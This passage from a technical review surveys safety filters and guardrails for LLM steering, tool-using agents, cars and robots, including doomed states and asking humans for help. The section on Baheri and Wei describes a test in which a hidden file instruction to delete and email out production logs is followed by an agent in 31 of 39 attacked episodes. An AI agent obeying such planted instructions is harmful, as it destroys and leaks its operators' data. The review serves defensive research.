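When the value falls too low, the method tries small random changes to the internal state and keeps the one that gives the highest value. The table covers only prompts that led to offensive responses without steering, and shows how often each method made the response inoffensive.

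| Model | SAP | RE-Control | Karnik and Bansal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 33.4% | 84.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 19.0% | 48.4% | 73.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6% | 38.0% | 69.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 16.9% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 40.4% | 67.4% |

The same classifier was used to train the value function and evaluate the results, which favours the new method. Steering also made the responses less coherent. One steered response includes a question about how you would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm", which is inoffensive but makes no sense.

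Karnik and Bansal's value describes what the model will write if nobody intervenes, so a value below zero identifies a state where this particular policy fails. They call a harmful completion inevitable from such a state, but the success of steering is evidence that many of these states could still have avoided one. Cao and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because it estimates how the language model tends to continue rather than the best continuation available.

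### An agent that cannot wait

An early permitted step can leave a software agent with no safe option. In one of Pandya and colleagues' tasks, a shopping agent must get a cart's total down to $50 or less before checkout and can remove only five items. Suppose the cart contains five items at $30 and three at $12, a total of $186. Removing the five expensive items leaves $36. If the agent removes a $12 item first, it breaks no rule, but its four remaining removals can only bring the total down to $54. Refusing to act doesn't help, because the checkout happens anyway.

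Pandya and colleagues trained a guardrail called ReGuard for such situations. It is a small Llama model that learns both the discounted safety value and a recovery policy from simulated outcomes. When the value indicates an action would lead to failure, ReGuard replaces the action instead of just blocking it. ReGuard succeeded on seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same Llama model without this training. GPT-4o also succeeded on seven without special training, but eight carts are too few to rank the methods.

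The driving task provides better evidence. A language model reads a description of the road and chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead. It cannot brake. The table shows how often each recovery policy reached the goal or failed when it controlled the car throughout.

| Recovery policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with access to the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
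| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdicts on single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

(The GPT-5 result dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to newer models.)

In another experiment, Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor to flag an action only if the very next state would be a failure. They paired it with a recovery policy that reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs when it controlled the car throughout. The combination did little better than having no guardrail, because the warning often came when the car could no longer avoid a crash. When the monitor refused to act instead, it had the lowest failure rate of all, but only because each refusal ended the simulation before the crash, which is the kind of plan LaValle excluded.

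ReGuard makes dangerous errors too. It flagged as unsafe only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed. ReGuard also needs a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are harmful, and many software tasks don't have one.

### Blocking an action and finding another

A guardrail that blocks harmful calls can leave an agent in deadlock. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small open models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A verifier, running on the same model as the agent, checked each action and sent rejected ones back for revision. It intercepted up to 94 per cent of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks without a violation. After the verifier intervened, the success rate ranged from 21 per cent on simpler tasks to nearly zero on complex shop orders.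 The verifier did not guarantee safety either, because after three attempts the system accepted the last proposal anyway.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) had more success in a much smaller environment, a simulated file system with five tools and the option to halt. Its filter reduces the agent's history to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write and whether it has obtained confirmation. The filter uses logs of earlier runs to calculate the highest risk of harm that any sequence of permitted calls could create within the time limit. It then forbids individual calls until that risk is within a set limit.

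The logs contained no harmful runs, so a simpler filter that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities certified zero risk, even though a hostile controller could cause harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter, which treats calls missing from the logs as maximally uncertain, stopped the hostile controller while forbidding only about 4 per cent of the possible combinations of state and call.

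They then ran seven controllers, including Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, for 150 episodes each. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the largest model followed the instruction in 31 of 39 attacked episodes. With the filter, no controller caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes. The largest model's success rate, at the setting with no randomness, was 55.3 per cent with or without the filter.

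For the middle-sized model, the filter raised the success rate from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent. This model tended to change permissions before getting confirmation. When the filter blocked the change and prompted the model again, it got the confirmation. With so few tools, a second attempt is fairly likely to find a safe call, which may explain part of the difference from Sah and colleagues' results. The smallest model, also run with no randomness, never completed the task but always halted safely.

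A guardrail can also suggest the alternative. With *LEANGUARD* (2026), the model can use feedback to correct a denied call, or the system can repair the call and supply a proof. But recovery has its own risks. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes agents that choose an unprotected route when a protection service fails, with no attacker involved.

### Which guarantees carry over

Baheri and Wei assume that halting is safe from every state where no harm has yet occurred. Under this assumption, a filter that permits only halting has zero risk, so the remaining problem is keeping the agent useful. The assumption holds in their file system, but not for the shopping cart or the moving car. It can also fail halfway through an ordinary task. For example, if an agent locks a hospital's records for an update and then halts, doctors can't access them.

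Undoing an action cannot always substitute for stopping. According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup therefore cannot undo the disclosure of a secret. In the paper's tests, restoring a saved file also erased changes that someone else had made in the meantime.

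An irreversible action can still leave a recoverable state. For example, nobody can unsend a correct invoice, but sending it doesn't make a later violation unavoidable, so a filter that forbids every irreversible action is stricter than safety requires. *POLAR* (2026) derives a recovery sequence before anyone approves a call, much as a planner keeps a safe ending available. The sequence helps only if it still works when the agent needs it.

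The proof that a safe ending always exists applies fully to output formats that software can check exactly. It is more reliable there than for a car, because the result of adding a token can be predicted without error. But the proof covers only the form of the output. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that a program with valid syntax can still do the wrong thing.

Some guarantees also hold for any controller behind the filter. Baheri and Wei's certificate remains valid when a company replaces the language model, as long as the tools, permissions and definition of harm stay the same. ReGuard also worked with three different models, but this result is experimental and has no proof. Neither ReGuard nor Karnik and Bansal's monitor comes with a proof that the states it labels safe form a controlled invariant set. Both also depend on a learned model to recognise danger, so a harm that this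 model misses can pass unnoticed.

Baheri and Wei's certificate requires the chosen facts to include everything in the history that affects what happens next. They prove that if the probabilities of the next state can still vary with the rest of the history by a total of η, the certified risk over T steps rises by at most Tη/2. In the file system, the largest difference they measured was 0.08, less than chance could produce, so it is not evidence of a problem. But a real difference of that size could add as much as 0.4 to the risk over ten steps, and the whole risk budget was 0.05. Their statistical test detected the omission when they deliberately removed the fact about confirmation. Passing the test does not prove that the facts are complete, because the test examines only states in the logs and one earlier step of history.

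## What should a controller do once a violation cannot be avoided?

Even an exact safety filter protects a system only while its state is recoverable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that leaves safe actions alone and replaces all others with safe ones, but the definition covers only states in the recoverable set. Outside that set, the filter has no safe action to substitute, and a hard constraint does not determine what the controller should do. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists a fallback for failed optimisation among a filter's requirements.

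A system can start in a doomed state, or something the filter's model left out can push it into one. Afonso and Galvão, in *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC*, name model errors, outside disturbances, noise and faults as the usual causes. Other agents are another cause. In January 2026 a nine-year-old in Santa Monica hurried into the road between two stopped vehicles, in front of a driverless Waymo car travelling at 17 mph. The car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact below 6 mph. If that is right, braking had removed at least seven eighths of the car's kinetic energy.

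### What to minimise

The model car 5.0 m from the wall at 10 m/s will crash whatever it does. Under full braking, it hits the wall at the eighth step, at 3 m/s. If it coasts, it hits at the sixth step, at 10 m/s and with eleven times the energy. Full braking therefore delays the violation the longest and makes it the least severe.

Delaying a violation and reducing its severity are still different aims. After six steps of full braking, the car is 0.5 m from the wall at 4 m/s. It will hit the wall at the eighth step whether or not it brakes during the seventh, but braking reduces the impact speed from 4 m/s to 3 m/s. A controller that only counts the steps until a violation, as feasible policy iteration can do outside its feasible region, rates the two impacts equally.

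When a violation can end, reducing the total violation and returning to the constraint set soon also matter. Suppose the wall is replaced by a railway track 2 m wide, with clear road beyond it, and the constraint is that the car must not be on the track. The car still cannot stop in time.

| | Full braking | Coasting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step on the track | 8th | 6th |
| Greatest distance from the nearer edge of the track | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
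| Steps spent on the track | all from the 8th on | 1 |
| Back in the constraint set | never | 7th step |

Braking delays the violation and keeps it shallow, but it leaves the car standing on the track. Coasting is better for the other two aims. The car should get across if a train is due soon, but brake if people are standing in the middle of the track. The constraint "stay off the track" doesn't distinguish these cases, so an engineer also has to supply a measure of harm.

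Even the last two aims can conflict. *Minimal time crisis versus minimum time to reach a viability kernel* studies a predator-prey population in which the controller can raise the predators' death rate to keep the number of prey above a threshold. One policy reaches the recoverable set as fast as possible, and another minimises the total time spent below the threshold. An earlier version, *About viability and minimal time crisis problem for the Lotka-Volterra prey-predator model*, reports that the second policy spends less time in violation from a large set of starting states. The policies can differ because the time taken to reach the recoverable set includes periods when there are still enough prey, which the second policy does not try to shorten.

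Afonso and Galvão describe a minimal-time method for predictive control. The controller first solves the problem without the state constraints and finds the step from which the plan satisfies them all. It then enforces the constraints from one step earlier, and repeats this until no plan can satisfy them. The last plan that worked has the shortest initial period without constraints, but nothing limits the size of the violation during that period. A soft constraint uses slack to trade the size of the violation against its duration.

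In a comparison of the minimal-time and soft methods, an object started at rest at position 1.5 and had to come within 0.5 of the origin, with limits on its speed and acceleration. The minimal-time method satisfied all the constraints sooner. With smaller penalties, the soft method behaved more like a controller with no constraints.

With several constraints, the engineer also has to decide which to relax first. Physical limits must be kept, but Afonso and Galvão describe methods that relax operating limits in order of priority. One example of an operating limit is a temperature range chosen to favour a profitable reaction.

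### One filter for both kinds of state

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use peak harm as their measure and have the same two aims as Yu and colleagues: the highest reward without a violation from recoverable states, and the lowest possible peak of h from doomed ones. Instead of training a single policy for both aims, they use separate networks:

- A safety critic estimates the peak harm that will follow a given action if the agent then does its best to limit harm. It learns from the discounted update described earlier.
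- A backup policy proposes the least harmful action, which the critic needs for its own training.
- A filter takes the state and a proposed action and outputs a correction.
- A task policy proposes the actions. It learns from reward alone, but with the filter in place, so it adapts to the corrections.

The filter is trained to minimise

(size of the correction)² + λ × max{0, predicted peak harm + δ}

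where δ is a small safety margin and λ is a weight that grows during training. If some action has a predicted peak harm of at most −δ, the second term can be zero, and a large λ leads the filter to the closest such action. If no action does, the second term is positive everywhere, and the same large λ leads it close to the action with the lowest predicted harm. The filter doesn't have to decide which case it is in.

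The model car shows why λ must be large. Suppose the critic is perfect, there is no margin, and the task policy proposes coasting at 10 m/s. At 5.9 m from the wall, the car must brake at 6 m/s² or more to stay recoverable. At 5.0 m, it can no longer stop before the wall, but each 1 m/s² of braking in this step reduces the final overshoot by 0.1 m. With λ = 200, the filter brakes at exactly 6 m/s² at 5.9 m and as hard as possible at 5.0 m. With λ = 50, it brakes at 2.5 m/s² in both states, which makes a violation unavoidable from 5.9 m and hardly slows the car at 5.0 m.

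### From a moving point to a falling robot

In the first test, a point on a line had to keep its position between −1 and 1, with its acceleration limited to 1. The reward drew it towards −2 or 2, outside this range. Of 4,096 random starts, 350 were doomed. From the recoverable starts, FAITH had no violations and earned more reward than any other method without violations. From the doomed starts, its mean peak harm was 0.15, the same as that of the analytically optimal controller. A policy trained with a penalty of 100 times the harm did equally well on this measure.

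This is strong evidence that the filter learned what it was meant to learn, but this problem makes it easy to choose between aims, because full braking from a start where a violation is unavoidable delays the violation, limits its peak and shortens it.

The harder test used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, near a region representing a person. Harm was the greatest depth to which any part of the robot entered the region. In one task, the robot walked from rest, so it could always stay safe by standing still. In the other, it was pushed at the start of each run. The barrier filters in the table treat the robot as a point whose velocity the controller sets directly.

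| Method | Walking: safe, reward | Pushed: safe, reward | Peak depth when every method failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 80.4%, 2,428 | 21.5%, 123 | 0.253 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0 | 99.95%, 2,094 | 84.5%, 116 | 0.172 |
| Barrier filter, gain 1 | 99.7%, 2,362 | 78.6%, 117 | 0.165 |
| FAITH | 99.95%, 2,365 | 85.5%, 80 | 0.153 |

On the walking task, FAITH matched the safest barrier filter and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered reward. On the pushing task, its lead over the best barrier filter is about 38 runs in 4,096, which could be chance. The depths also varied widely from run to run. The last column covers starts from which every tested method failed, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim that a violation was unavoidable from every one of them.

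After a strong push, the robot stopped trying to balance and fell away from the protected region, even though it had no separately programmed falling mode. It landed on its legs and torso because the task reward penalised contact with the head and hands most. A real G1 did the same beside a stack of boxes, but Zhang and colleagues report no statistics from the hardware.

All this follows from measuring harm by depth of entry into the region. Falling over doesn't count, so the filter will sacrifice balance for a few centimetres of clearance. Speed doesn't count either, so a gentle touch that goes 10 cm into the region scores worse than a hard blow that goes 5 cm. Zhang and colleagues list impact severity and human injury among the things their evaluation leaves out.

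### Asking for help

A person can sometimes help when a system cannot recover on its own. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to recognise irreversible states, from which they could not return to where they had started, such as when a robot arm has pushed its object off the table. Such a state need not involve a safety violation, but the agent cannot make further progress without help.

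PAINT trains a classifier to estimate whether a state is reversible, and the agent requests a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. The person who performs the reset also labels the recent states. They need to check only a few, because every state after an irreversible one is irreversible too. They can check the middle state of the record, discard the half whose labels are now known, and repeat, which takes about 15 checks for 25,000 steps.

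In a simulated maze, PAINT needed 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. On two object-handling tasks it requested 80 and 124 resets, roughly one every 25,000 steps. The classifier also marked large reversible parts of the maze as irreversible, which did no harm there because the route to the goal didn't pass through them. Xie and colleagues worried more about the opposite error, in which an agent fails to recognise an irreversible state and continues for a long time without requesting a reset.

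PAINT asks for help once the agent is stuck, which works for an object on the floor because the object will stay there. The doomed car has only 0.8 seconds left, so a system like it has to ask before it enters the doomed state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, study an agent that asks a mentor what to do whenever its state is unlike those it has seen. They prove that, even if some mistakes are permanent, the agent asks less and less often and the average gap between its reward and the mentor's approaches zero.

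The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, and that the mentor answers before the agent acts. Learning can be very slow. The bound on total regret grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of state dimensions. Halving the average regret that the bound allows takes 64 times as many steps with two dimensions, and about 4 million times as many with ten.

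Asking a person for help can also fail. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods such as PAINT don't account for whether an intervention is likely to work. The robot in this study predicts both how well it would do alone and how much a person would help, and learns from past missions when to ask. Twenty people each supervised a four-legged Spot robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking images.

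| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time (s) | | 14.0 | 11.0 |

Fewer, better-timed requests led to more exploration and a lower reported workload. But even with the learned rule, more than a third of alerts brought no useful help. Recovery took 11 seconds on average, which is a short enough wait for a robot stuck in a passage.

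Delays also grow when many machines request help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes requested human confirmation of what to do at dark traffic signals. A spike in these requests created a backlog and added to congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In the Santa Monica crash, the remote assistant became involved after the impact, calling the emergency services and directing the car to the kerb.

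### Does planning for violations weaken the constraint?

All these rules apply only where no safe action exists. This restriction answers the objection that a controller can trade a violation against something else once the violation has a penalty. In the problem that Zhang and colleagues set out, no amount of reward justifies a violation from a recoverable state. Slack with a suitable linear penalty, described earlier, has the same effect.

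That reply is correct for the exact problem, but a trained filter has a finite λ. When Zhang and colleagues cut the largest λ to half its original value in the moving-point test, the share of safe runs from recoverable starts fell only from 100 per cent to 99.99 per cent, but at a quarter of the original value it was 0.01 per cent. Setting λ modestly too low can therefore make the filter allow violations that it could have avoided.

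The objection applies more strongly to how people judge such systems. Plaut and colleagues criticise standards that compare an agent only with the best it could still do after its own mistakes. By such a standard, an agent that has ruined everything is a success, because no action would now make any difference. Waymo makes a comparison of this kind in its account of the crash. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car reacted well, but the comparison doesn't show whether such a driver would have been driving at 17 mph there. When NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened its investigation, it noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles had been nearby.

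The controller's response also depends on telling doomed states from recoverable ones. If a filter treats the car at 5.0 m and 10 m/s as safe and lets it coast for one more step, the car will hit at 5 m/s instead of 3 m/s even with full braking from then on, with nearly three times the kinetic energy.

A controller may also treat an avoidable violation as unavoidable, and the consequences depend on what it minimises. Suppose the car is 5.6 m from the railway track at 10 m/s. It can stop in 5.5 m, but a cautious model assumes braking at 9.5 m/s² and predicts that the car will stop 18 cm onto the track. A controller that minimises the peak violation still brakes fully, and the car stops 10 cm short of the track. A controller that minimises time on the track coasts, because the model predicts that braking would leave the car there permanently, while coasting would take it across after two steps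 in violation. This causes a violation that full braking would have avoided.

The second controller should therefore assume weak brakes when it decides whether a state is safe to enter, and strong brakes when it decides whether to give up on stopping. If the brakes then turn out to be weak, the car will stop on the track.
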